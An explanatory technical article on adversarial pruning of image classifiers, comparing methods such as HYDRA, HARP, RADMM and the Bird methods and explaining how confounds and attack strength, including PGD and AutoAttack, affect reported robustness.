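# Testing adversarial pruning methods under strong attacks, equal sparsity and equal training

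## What adversarial pruning is and why its results are hard to compare

Adversarial pruning removes most of a neural network's weights while trying to keep the network accurate on both ordinary inputs and adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. Pruning dates from the late 1980s and makes networks small enough for devices with little memory or computing power. Research on adversarial examples grew quickly from 2013 onwards and matters most where an attacker has something to gain, as in malware detection or face recognition. Adversarial pruning combines these two lines of research for uses such as a car's camera, which may need a network that is both small and hard to fool.

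*Adversarial Pruning*, a survey by Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), covers more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness, 26 of which propose a new method. Studies disagree even on whether pruning helps or harms robustness. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) cites one study in which heavy pruning substantially reduced robustness and two in which pruning improved it. Dangarikar and Merkel suspect that the results conflict because the studies differed in what was pruned, when, by what rule and after what kind of training.

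### Weights, masks and sparsity

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies what it receives by numbers called weights. Training adjusts every weight a little at a time to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training data. The network before any pruning is called the dense network.

To prune it, a researcher sets some weights to zero and holds them there. The mask is a list with one entry per weight: 1 for a weight that stays, 0 for a weight that goes. Sparsity is the share of zeros. If a network has p weights and the target sparsity is s, then k = p(1 − s) weights remain, so a network of ten million weights keeps one million at 90% sparsity. In the survey, Piras and colleagues write pruning as a search for the best mask:

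$$m^* \in \arg\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

θ stands for the weights, m for the mask, and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication. ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask, and L is the loss on training image x_i with correct label y_i. The solution is the mask with the lowest total loss among all masks with at most k ones.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a network of useful size, because there are too many masks to try. Even a layer of 100 weights, of which 10 may stay, has about 17 trillion possible masks. The usual training algorithm can't search for the mask directly either, because it works by small adjustments and a mask entry can only be 0 or 1. Every practical method therefore approximates the solution by ranking weights for removal, and the rule it uses to rank them is called its pruning criterion. Magnitude pruning, the simplest, removes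 the weights with the smallest absolute values, assuming they matter least. A more elaborate criterion gives each weight an adjustable score and keeps the k weights with the highest scores. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied this criterion to robust networks.

Total sparsity does not determine how many weights each layer loses. A method can remove the same share from every layer, or it can rank all the network's weights together, so that some layers may lose nearly all their weights and others very few. This division across layers is called the layer-wise allocation, and it is a separate decision from which weights to remove within a layer, although papers often present the two as one method.

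Methods also differ in what they remove. Unstructured pruning removes single weights, while structured pruning removes whole channels or whole filters (the small blocks of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image). Removing filters leaves a smaller network that runs faster on any hardware, whereas scattered zeros bring only a limited speed-up without special support. However, unstructured pruning usually preserves more accuracy at the same sparsity because it can remove any weight. Maintaining accuracy is therefore usually harder at 90% structured sparsity than at 90% unstructured sparsity.

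### Before, during or after training

The most common procedure is to train the dense network, prune it, and then train the remaining weights further. This last step, called fine-tuning, repairs some of the damage from pruning. Some researchers prune to the target sparsity in one step, while others alternate between pruning and fine-tuning several times. Of the 26 methods in the survey, 15 prune after training in this way.

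Six methods are classed as pruning before training. They follow the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that can match the whole when trained alone. Most of them do train the dense network for a while to find a mask, but they then reset the surviving weights to their random starting values and train the sparse network from scratch. The other five prune during training. They remove weights and restore some removed earlier, so the mask and weights develop together. The final sparse network gets very different amounts of training under the three timings, and this alone can affect its accuracy.

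### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An attack must be limited in how much it can change an image, because unlimited changes could turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255. This means the attacker can raise or lower each pixel's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly after a particular attack with a particular limit.

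The standard defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated as a problem with two nested parts. For a finite training set it reads:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner part, the attack, searches for the change δ_i to image x_i that raises the loss most, with no pixel value changing by more than ε. The outer part, the training, searches for weights that keep the loss low even on these worst-case images.

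The inner part has no exact solution either, so researchers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit and repeats three steps:

1. Work out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by a fixed amount in that direction.
2. Pull any value that has moved more than ε from the original image back to the limit.
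3. Pull any value that has left the valid range of 0 to 255 back inside it.

If a pixel starts at its original value of 100, with a step of 2 and a limit of 8, four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would raise it to 110, but the second rule returns it to 108.

PGD may miss a harmful change, so measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate, and a stronger attack can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

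### The combined problem

Adversarial pruning puts the two formulas together:

$$m^* \in \arg\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Adversarial pruning looks for the mask whose network has the lowest loss under attack. Each candidate mask needs its own attack, because an input change that fools the dense network may not fool the pruned one. Fine-tuning, normally also by adversarial training, then adjusts the remaining weights.

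Adversarial pruning can be expected to be harder than ordinary pruning. Mądry and colleagues illustrate why with points from two classes on a plane. A straight line may separate the points, but a robust boundary must also separate the small squares around them, each representing all the permitted changes to one image. That boundary may have to bend in many places. A more complicated boundary should require a network with more capacity, roughly more weights, and pruning removes weights.

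Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their smallest network reached 98.25% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 0% under attack. With adversarial training it scored 11.35% on both, the same as labeling every image "1". But when they started with a network four times as wide and pruned whole filters during adversarial training until it was as small as the first, it reached 96.22% clean and 89.41% robust accuracy. The small network could evidently represent a robust boundary, but training from scratch had failed to find it. Robustness therefore depends a good deal on how a network reached its final size, as well as on how many weights it has.

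Pruning to moderate sparsity may barely reduce robustness. Dangarikar and Merkel removed 80% of the weights from a small MNIST network, and its accuracy under PGD fell from 91.2% to 89.6%, with a spread of about one point between runs. MNIST is an unusually easy dataset, though, and the result is weak evidence of what would happen with photographs or at 99% sparsity.

### Where a reported gain can come from

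Suppose two papers each propose a new criterion and test it on the same type of network with CIFAR-10. Both papers and all their numbers are invented.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 90% | 90% |
| Layer-wise allocation | same share in every layer | different share in each layer |
| Fine-tuning | 100 passes through the data | 20 passes through the data |
| Attack | AutoAttack | PGD, 10 steps |
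| Number of runs | 1 | 1 |
| Robust accuracy | 45% | 49% |

Paper B's four-point lead in the table could come from the pruning criterion, the layer-wise allocation, the training, the attack, or chance. Each of the last four can have a large enough effect to matter, so the table does not show which criterion is better.

The difference in attack could account for all four points. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the same dense network scored about five points lower under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, than under ten-step PGD (48.51% versus 53.58%).

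Training can matter even more. Pang and colleagues also found that a slight change in weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. In ordinary pruning, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, retested a simple 2017 method that removes the filters with the smallest weights. They fine-tuned for longer and with larger adjustments than its inventors had. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the old method then beat the published accuracy of seven out of ten newer methods while speeding up the network at least as much. They conclude that a pruning method should get credit only for gains that come from the pruning step, so methods being compared should share the same dense network and the same fine-tuning. Most pruning papers match only the dense network.

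Papers that start from different dense networks often try to correct for the difference by reporting the change in accuracy from the dense network. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues showed in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) that this correction can fail. They pruned two differently trained copies of one architecture with two versions of magnitude pruning. When they compared changes in accuracy, the weaker version on one copy appeared to beat the stronger version on the other, although it never won when both started from the same copy. The same caution applies to retained robustness, which is the pruned network's robust accuracy divided by the dense network's.

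Randomly shuffling the mask within each layer separates the effect of allocation from that of the criterion, because every layer keeps the same number of weights but no longer the ones the criterion chose. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) reports that this shuffling lowers accuracy for magnitude pruning after training, so the choice of individual weights matters there. For four methods that prune before training, however, Singh and Liu (2021) report in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* that accuracy stays the same and sometimes improves. Any benefit from those criteria therefore came from how many weights they left in each layer. Both results concern ordinary pruning, so criteria designed for robustness need to be tested separately.

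Chance can also account for differences between results. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) reports that magnitude pruning yields different masks from identical starting weights when only the order of the training data changes. The effect on accuracy is usually modest, but it can be large near the sparsity at which a network begins to fail. Blalock and colleagues saw clean accuracies of 88% and 61% from runs that differed only in their random seed. In adversarial pruning, *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain from 46.76% to 47.27% for one method at 90% sparsity, with standard deviations of 1.34 and 1.09 points, so the half-point gain is weak evidence of an improvement. For another method at 95% sparsity, it reports a gain of 1.2 points with standard deviations below half a point, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

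Readers can rarely tell from published numbers how much of a claimed improvement comes from the pruning criterion. Of the 81 papers on ordinary pruning that Blalock and colleagues examined, more than a quarter didn't compare their method with any earlier one, and another quarter compared it with only one. Piras and colleagues had the same problem with adversarial pruning in 2024 and had to build a common benchmark before they could compare methods. Isolating the criterion's effect requires giving both methods the same sparsity, allocation, training and attack, and repeating the runs to measure how much results vary by chance.

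## How the main methods choose weights, and what their papers reported

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights whether the network was trained on clean images or adversarial ones. Most designers of adversarial pruning methods regard this as its main weakness. Sehwag and colleagues made this criticism most directly when they introduced HYDRA in 2020, arguing that magnitude pruning is a rule of thumb inherited from ordinary training and that it lowers accuracy much more when the training is adversarial. A small weight might matter little for clean images but still help the network withstand an attack. They therefore used the adversarial loss to choose which weights to remove.

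Sehwag and colleagues reported that at 99% sparsity HYDRA raised robust accuracy over earlier methods by up to 11.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.8 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 3.2 on ImageNet. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, claimed that their method, HARP, maintains both clean and robust accuracy after removing 99% of the weights. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, base their proposal on the observation that heavily pruned weight matrices tend to be ill-conditioned, meaning they amplify changes in some directions far more than in others.

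The scores below are the ones that researchers published when they proposed these methods, and they are comparable only within a paper.

### How HYDRA learns a mask

HYDRA adapts an earlier technique for finding accurate subnetworks inside random networks. It works in five steps:

1. Train the dense network adversarially, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a score, starting from the weight's own value.
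3. Run adversarial images through the network, using only the k weights whose scores have the largest absolute values. All other weights count as zero.
4. Work out how the loss responds to every weight, including those left out, and adjust all the scores. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over the training data.
5. Fix the mask at the current top k, unfreeze those weights and fine-tune them by adversarial training.

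The top-k selection happens within each layer, so every layer loses the same share of its weights.

Step 4 needs an approximation. A slight change in one score usually leaves the top k as they were, so the loss does not move and its exact gradient (the slope that training follows) is zero. The usual remedy is to pretend that a mask entry rises and falls smoothly with the size of its score. Write θ_j for a frozen weight, m_j for its mask entry, s_j for its score, and w_j = θ_j m_j for the weight as the network uses it. Then

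$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial |s_j|} \approx \theta_j \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$$

If the right-hand side is negative, using more of weight j would lower the loss under attack, so the weight's score rises. This also applies to weights outside the top k, because the loss still has a slope at w_j = 0, so HYDRA can restore a weight it has left out.

Suppose a layer has weights of 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and only two can be kept. At first the mask keeps 0.9 and −0.5. If 0.3 does more than −0.5 to lower the adversarial loss on the images, its score will eventually exceed that of −0.5, and the mask will keep 0.9 and 0.3, a pair that magnitude pruning could never choose because 0.3 is smaller in magnitude than −0.5.

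The starting scores matter a great deal. For layer i, Sehwag and colleagues set them to

$$s_i^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{\text{fan-in}_i}} \cdot \frac{\theta_i}{\max|\theta_i|}$$

where fan-in is the number of inputs to each unit in the layer. Everything except θ_i is constant within a layer, so the scores start in exactly the order of the weights' magnitudes. HYDRA with no score training at all is magnitude pruning, and the search only has to improve on that mask.

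When Sehwag and colleagues started from random scores instead, the learned masks scored about three points lower in robust accuracy than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity. They did better only at 99%, by two to three points. Magnitude evidently carries a good deal of information about which weights a robust network needs, and HYDRA depends on that information.

### HYDRA's reported gains

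The main comparison used CIFAR-10 and VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network with about 15 million weights. HYDRA and magnitude pruning started from the same dense network. The attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Sparsity | Magnitude pruning, clean / robust | HYDRA, clean / robust | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 82.7 / 51.9 | 82.7 / 51.9 | – |
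| 90% | 78.8 / 47.7 | 80.5 / 49.5 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 76.7 / 45.2 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 63.2 / 34.1 | 73.2 / 41.7 | 7.6 |

HYDRA's lead grows with sparsity, and HYDRA also improves clean accuracy. A second architecture, Wide-ResNet-28-4, showed the same pattern, with robust gains of 1.4, 5.4 and 11.2 points. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where HYDRA reached 21.4% robust accuracy against 19.6% at 95% sparsity, and 13.0% against 9.8% at 99%. At 99% sparsity, both pruned networks had less than half of the dense network's 32.0%.

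This comparison is better controlled than many in the field, because it holds the dense network fixed and starts the search from the magnitude mask. However, learning the scores adds about a tenth to the total computation, and Sehwag and colleagues don't report how much the adversarial results vary between runs. This matters most for the largest gain, the 17.8 points on SVHN. At 99% sparsity the magnitude-pruned VGG-16 had nearly failed, with clean accuracy down from 90.5% to 50.4%, and networks close to failure can vary widely from run to run. At 95% sparsity, where both networks still worked well, HYDRA's lead on SVHN was only 1.3 points.

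It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on using an adversarial loss to find the mask. When Sehwag and colleagues repeated the comparison with ordinary training throughout, HYDRA still raised VGG-16's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.1% to 90.4% at 99% sparsity. Learning a mask from data therefore seems to help at extreme sparsity whatever the training goal, which may explain some of the gain in robustness.

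HYDRA gained almost nothing in some experiments. These used CROWN-IBP, a training method for provable robustness, on two small convolutional neural networks (CNNs) with 0.2 and 2.5 million weights. The results were reported as certified accuracy, which counts an image only if a calculation proves that no permitted change can alter the network's answer. Permitted changes were limited to 2/255, so the figures are not comparable with the PGD results above.

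| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller CNN, 90% sparsity | 42.4 | 42.9 |
| Smaller CNN, 95% sparsity | 40.3 | 40.0 |
| Larger CNN, 90% sparsity | 46.9 | 47.0 |
| Larger CNN, 95% sparsity | 46.1 | 46.2 |

A likelier explanation for these results than small size alone is that magnitude pruning had done little damage. The smaller CNN's certified accuracy was 42.0% before pruning and slightly higher after magnitude pruning to 90% sparsity. A better criterion can help only where magnitude pruning does harm, and under CROWN-IBP that happened at 99% sparsity, where HYDRA led by 12.2 points on the smaller CNN and 4.8 on the larger. With MixTrain, another training method for provable robustness, HYDRA beat magnitude pruning on the smaller CNN by 5.7 points at 90% sparsity and 14.3 at 95%, so small size alone did not prevent a gain.

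Sehwag and colleagues also compared HYDRA with RADMM, the 2019 method of Ye and colleagues, which shrinks weights gradually before removing the smallest. They used the same dense VGG-16 and the same adversarial training as Ye and colleagues. At 90% sparsity, HYDRA reached 45.1% robust accuracy and RADMM 44.4%. The figures were 44.7% and 43.6% at 95% sparsity, and 37.9% and 34.1% at 99%. HYDRA also led by 2.9 to 6.3 points on five other architectures at 99% sparsity. On a sixth, MobileNet-v2, which is already designed to be compact, HYDRA scored 26.4% and RADMM 10.0%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

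### Other ways of scoring weights

HARP takes over HYDRA's scores and adds one adjustable number per layer, which sets the share of weights that the layer keeps. It prunes after adversarial training and then fine-tunes. While it learns the scores and shares together, it adds a penalty to the adversarial loss:

$$\gamma \cdot \max\left\{\frac{\text{weights kept}}{\text{weights allowed}} - 1,\; 0\right\}$$

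The penalty is γ for a network that keeps twice as many weights as allowed, and zero for one that meets the target. Since the penalty depends only on the total, one layer can keep more weights if another keeps fewer. Each layer must keep a minimum share of its weights, 0.1% at 99% overall sparsity, so that none is removed entirely. HARP starts with a low γ, which favours robustness, and raises it in steps until the network reaches the target.

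Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARP with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, their dense VGG-16 scored 42.1%. At 99% sparsity, HARP scored 42.5%, HYDRA 36.2% and RADMM 32.2%. At 99.9%, the scores were 32.2%, 19.7% and 16.3%. The claim that HARP loses no accuracy at 99% sparsity does not extend to ImageNet, where its score fell from 28.8% to 11.2%, about one point above HYDRA.

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested the two parts of HARP separately, under ten-step PGD. One version learned only the layer shares and kept the initial ranking of weights by magnitude. The other learned only the scores and pruned every layer equally. At 99% sparsity on VGG-16, learned shares alone gave 46.7% accuracy, learned scores alone 39.8%, and both together 48.7%, so most of HARP's advantage at this sparsity came from the layer-wise allocation. At 99.9%, learned scores alone did better than learned shares alone, with 34.0% against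 28.0%. Even a ready-made allocation rule, LAMP, raised HYDRA from 41.5% to 48.0% at 99% sparsity, though on ImageNet such rules made HYDRA worse.

MAD, from *Masking Adversarial Damage* (2022), calculates its scores instead of learning them. After adversarial training, it estimates how much each weight matters to the adversarial loss, using an approximation to the loss's curvature. It then removes the weights that matter least and fine-tunes the rest. In the published results that Zhao and Wressnegger quote, pruning to 90% sparsity changed accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 from 50.2% to 51.8% for VGG-16 and from 53.3% to 53.0% for ResNet-18. Zhao and Wressnegger could not fully reproduce MAD's results, and their comparison with HARP uses the published figures. The two methods were about equal at 90% sparsity, but MAD did much worse at 99%.

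Robust scratch tickets (RST) use scores without ever training the weights. The method starts with a random network, learns a score for each weight under an adversarial loss, and keeps the highest-scoring weights at their random values. Piras and colleagues class it as pruning before training, although no training follows, because its inventors claim that the subnetwork is robust as soon as the search finds it. HYDRA's designers reported a similar result for a VGG-16 with ordinary training, which had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% under PGD. By removing half its weights, without fine-tuning, they found a subnetwork with 43.5% robust accuracy. In both cases, adversarial images guide the choice of every mask entry, so the search for the mask is a form of adversarial training.

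### Shrinking weights before removing the smallest

RADMM, PwoA and TwinRep also rank weights by magnitude. Unlike plain magnitude pruning, they first change the weights so that the smallest ones are safer to remove.

RADMM takes its name from the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general technique for optimisation under awkward constraints. It keeps two versions of each layer's weights: θ, which can take any values, and z, which must be sparse. A third quantity, u, accumulates the differences between them. Each round has three updates:

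$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ \text{adversarial loss}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta - z + u\|_2^2 \right]$$

$$z \leftarrow \text{the } k \text{ largest entries of } \theta + u, \text{ with zeros elsewhere}$$

$$u \leftarrow u + \theta - z$$

The first update is adversarial training with an added term that pulls the weights towards their sparse copy, and ρ sets the strength of the pull. A weight whose sparse copy is zero moves towards zero unless that would raise the adversarial loss too much. If the weight stays away from zero, u grows and the pull strengthens. By the end the surplus weights should be close to zero, so removing them should do little damage. The method removes the same share of weights from every layer. Ye and colleagues describe this as pruning and adversarial training at the same time, but Piras and colleagues class it as pruning after training, because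 the rounds begin with a trained robust network and fine-tuning follows.

Ye and colleagues claimed that RADMM can achieve both robustness and compression, and that pruning is essential for getting a small robust network. Their appendix compares RADMM with plain pruning and retraining on CIFAR-10, removing filters from ResNets of several widths to give ten pairs of starting and final sizes. RADMM had higher robust accuracy in eight pairs and trailed by less than 0.2 points in the other two. Its largest advantage was 1.8 points (38.0% against 36.2%), under the heaviest pruning, from sixteen units of width to one. Plain pruning and retraining was thus already close to RADMM in 2019 for most of these sizes, although Ye and colleagues add that it failed at high sparsity on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where RADMM succeeded.

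PwoA, short for *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (2022), also uses ADMM but saves computation by not generating new adversarial examples. It starts from an adversarially trained network. During pruning and fine-tuning, the smaller network learns to reproduce the robust network's outputs (distillation). An additional penalty, based on a measure of statistical dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, is meant to strengthen robustness further. The paper claims that this method transfers robustness from the dense network to the pruned one.

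TwinRep prunes during adversarial training. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, replace each weight w by a product of two numbers, a × b, and train both. The network computes the same function, but weight decay affects it differently. Ordinary weight decay penalises w², which is negligible for small weights (0.0001 for w = 0.01). Decay on the two factors penalises a² + b², which for a given product is at least 2|w|, or 0.02 in the example. Decay therefore keeps shrinking small weights until they reach zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning Rate* (2026) traces this effect to a 1998 proof for linear models.

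TwinRep then removes the products with the smallest magnitudes and multiplies the factors back together, so the finished network has its original form. The adversarial loss affects which weights are pruned only indirectly, by keeping useful weights large while weight decay shrinks the others. Li, Qiu and colleagues argue that earlier robust pruning methods perform poorly at high sparsity, and claim state-of-the-art results compared with both sparse robust training and robustness-aware pruning.

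### Ranking by magnitude alone

Flying Bird, Robust Bird and a 2020 method by Li, Wang and colleagues choose weights by magnitude, without a learned score or a special shrinking step. Their novelty is in when they find the mask and how little computation they need to find it. If one of them beats ordinary magnitude pruning, that isn't evidence against magnitude as a criterion for removing weights.

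Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, wanted to shorten adversarial training. They first trained the dense network against a fast single-step attack, removed the smallest 80% of the weights, and reset the rest to their starting values. They then trained this sparse network against PGD. In their VGG-16 experiment, the dense network that supplied the mask withstood the single-step attack on 89% of images but twenty-step PGD on only 0.4%. Its mask still worked about as well as one from a network trained against PGD, so a mask can apparently suit robust training even when the weights that produced it are not robust.

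Li, Wang and colleagues mainly claimed that their method was faster. On Wide-ResNet-34-10, a large network, the whole procedure took 69,552 seconds, compared with 134,764 for standard adversarial training, a reduction they report as 49%. Robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 50.4% with their method and 50.1% with standard adversarial training. They also disputed a finding by Ye and colleagues that lottery tickets fail under adversarial training on MNIST. Li, Wang and colleagues reproduced the failure with the same kind of small network but found working tickets with VGG-16, and concluded that the original network had been too small.

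Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, proposed the two "Bird" methods. Robust Bird starts with ordinary training, without attacks. After each pass through the data, it records which weights magnitude pruning would remove, and it stops when this list barely changes, usually early on. The remaining subnetwork then goes through adversarial training. Piras and colleagues list the mask search as adversarial, but Chen and colleagues report that ordinary training worked better, giving up to 1.27 points more robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 than an adversarial search.

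Flying Bird prunes during adversarial training and can restore pruned weights. It starts with a random mask and updates it every 2,000 training steps. Each update removes a share of the smallest-magnitude weights and restores an equal number at other positions, where the adversarial loss has the steepest gradient. Restored weights start at zero. A variant, Flying Bird+, also varies the sparsity. It prunes more when the gap between robust accuracy on training and held-out images widens, and restores more when the loss on held-out images stops improving.

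Chen and colleagues claimed that sparsity improves robustness as well as saving computation. Their evidence is unusually informative because it includes one-shot magnitude pruning. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD. "Best" is the robust accuracy of the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, and "final" is the robust accuracy at the end of training.

| Method | Sparsity | Best | Final |
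|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 0% | 51.10 | 43.61 |
| One-shot magnitude pruning | 90% | 49.31 | 46.11 |
| Robust Bird | 90% | 49.09 | 46.56 |
| Flying Bird | 90% | 50.97 | 48.10 |
| Flying Bird+ | 90% | 50.88 | 49.27 |

In the table, Robust Bird's best robust accuracy is 0.2 points lower than that of one-shot magnitude pruning, although Chen and colleagues write that it has clear advantages on every measure. Its real advantage is that it needs about 85% less training computation at this sparsity. Flying Bird does better, leading magnitude pruning by 1.7 points for the best version and 2.0 for the final one.

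Whether sparsity appears to improve robustness depends on whether one compares the networks at the end of training or at their best. Flying Bird+ beats the dense network by 5.7 points at the end of training, but by then the dense network has lost 7.5 points to overfitting, which means fitting the training images at the expense of new ones. When both networks are at their best, the dense network leads by 0.2 points. At 80% sparsity, Flying Bird+ leads that comparison by 0.6 points, the largest such gain that Chen and colleagues claim.

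## Choosing an attack strong enough to test the claim

Sehwag and colleagues tested HYDRA mainly with 50 steps of PGD, Chen and colleagues used 20 steps, and Zhao and Wressnegger used AutoAttack for HARP's main results. These scores are upper limits on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the network on some of the images on which these attacks failed.

Nobody can calculate the true robust accuracy of most networks of useful size. The problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). Certified accuracy gives a lower limit and accuracy under attack gives an upper one, but the lower limit is usually much too low unless the network was trained for certification. For one MNIST network trained this way, the certificate guarantees 93.32% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack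 reduced the measured figure to 93.96% (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). The published figure of 96.38% was therefore at least 2.4 points too high.

A weak attack can distort a comparison because it overstates the robustness of some methods far more than others. When Croce and Hein retested published CIFAR-10 defences with stronger attacks, one defence's robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, while that of a network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. The first defence went from about 20 points ahead to about 17 points behind. A pruning method can likewise appear better because its networks are harder for one attack to fool.

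### How PGD fails

PGD can stop too early. The network that Mądry and colleagues tested lost another four percentage points of accuracy when they increased the number of steps from seven to twenty. But the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes, and in most runs the loss levelled off after the first few steps. Only very small step sizes kept the loss rising for longer, and their final results were no better.

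The step size matters as much as the number of steps. With a limit of 8/255 and a step of 0.5/255, ten steps from the original image can change a pixel value by at most 5/255, so the attack cannot reach the limit. A step of 16/255 is too large, because it can move a pixel from one end of the permitted range to the other. Croce and Hein found that a step of a quarter of the limit worked best on average, but the best size varied between networks. Using one step size for every pruned network may therefore make the attack less effective on some than on others.

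A third failure comes from the loss. PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, the same loss that most classifiers minimise in training. The network gives each class i a raw score z_i, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities p_i that add up to 1. For an image x of class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

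If the network is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0. All the terms are then close to 0, and a computer with limited precision rounds them to exactly 0. The loss has saturated, so PGD has no direction to follow.

This happened with a CIFAR-10 network that had 81.3% clean accuracy. An attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy to 79.7%, while an attack on another loss reduced it to 41.2%. To confirm the cause, Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. This doesn't change the network's predictions, because the highest logit stays the highest, but it restored the gradient and made ordinary PGD far more effective.

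Saturation is one form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them. Masking can also come from a network's design. A defence called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in a layer, so a tiny change to the image can switch units on or off and make the output jump. The gradient at one point is then a poor guide to the output nearby. Removing weights with a fixed mask creates no such jumps, because the same weights are missing for every image. But pruning and fine-tuning can change the scale of the logits, so pruned networks should still be tested for gradient masking.

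### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers would not have to tune an attack for each network. It runs four attacks in a fixed order with fixed settings.

The first is APGD, or Auto-PGD, on the cross-entropy loss. It follows the gradient as PGD does, but adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement. If P pulls an image back inside the permitted range and η is the step size, the update for a limit on each pixel value is

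$$u^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta \,\text{sign}\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\big)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(u^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

The step size starts at twice the limit, or 16/255 for a limit of 8/255. In a run of 100 steps, APGD reviews it after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
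- The last review left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

At the first review, for example, APGD keeps the step size at 16/255 only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. After each halving, it continues from the best image it has found. The large early steps explore the permitted range, and the smaller later ones refine the best result.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum. On the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where PGD did best with very large steps that made it behave like a random search.

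The second attack is APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_π1 is the highest logit and z_π3 the third highest. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so the loss rises as that difference falls and becomes positive when the network misclassifies the input. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change the loss, because the numerator and denominator scale equally. Adding a constant to every logit does not change it either, because the formula contains only differences between logits.

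Suppose the three highest logits are 8, 5 and 2, and the correct class has the highest. The DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives a loss of −300/600, which is still −0.5, but it raises the probability of the correct class from 95% to so close to 100% that the cross-entropy gradient disappears.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to push the image into one chosen wrong class t:

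$$\text{Targeted-DLR}(x,y,t) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

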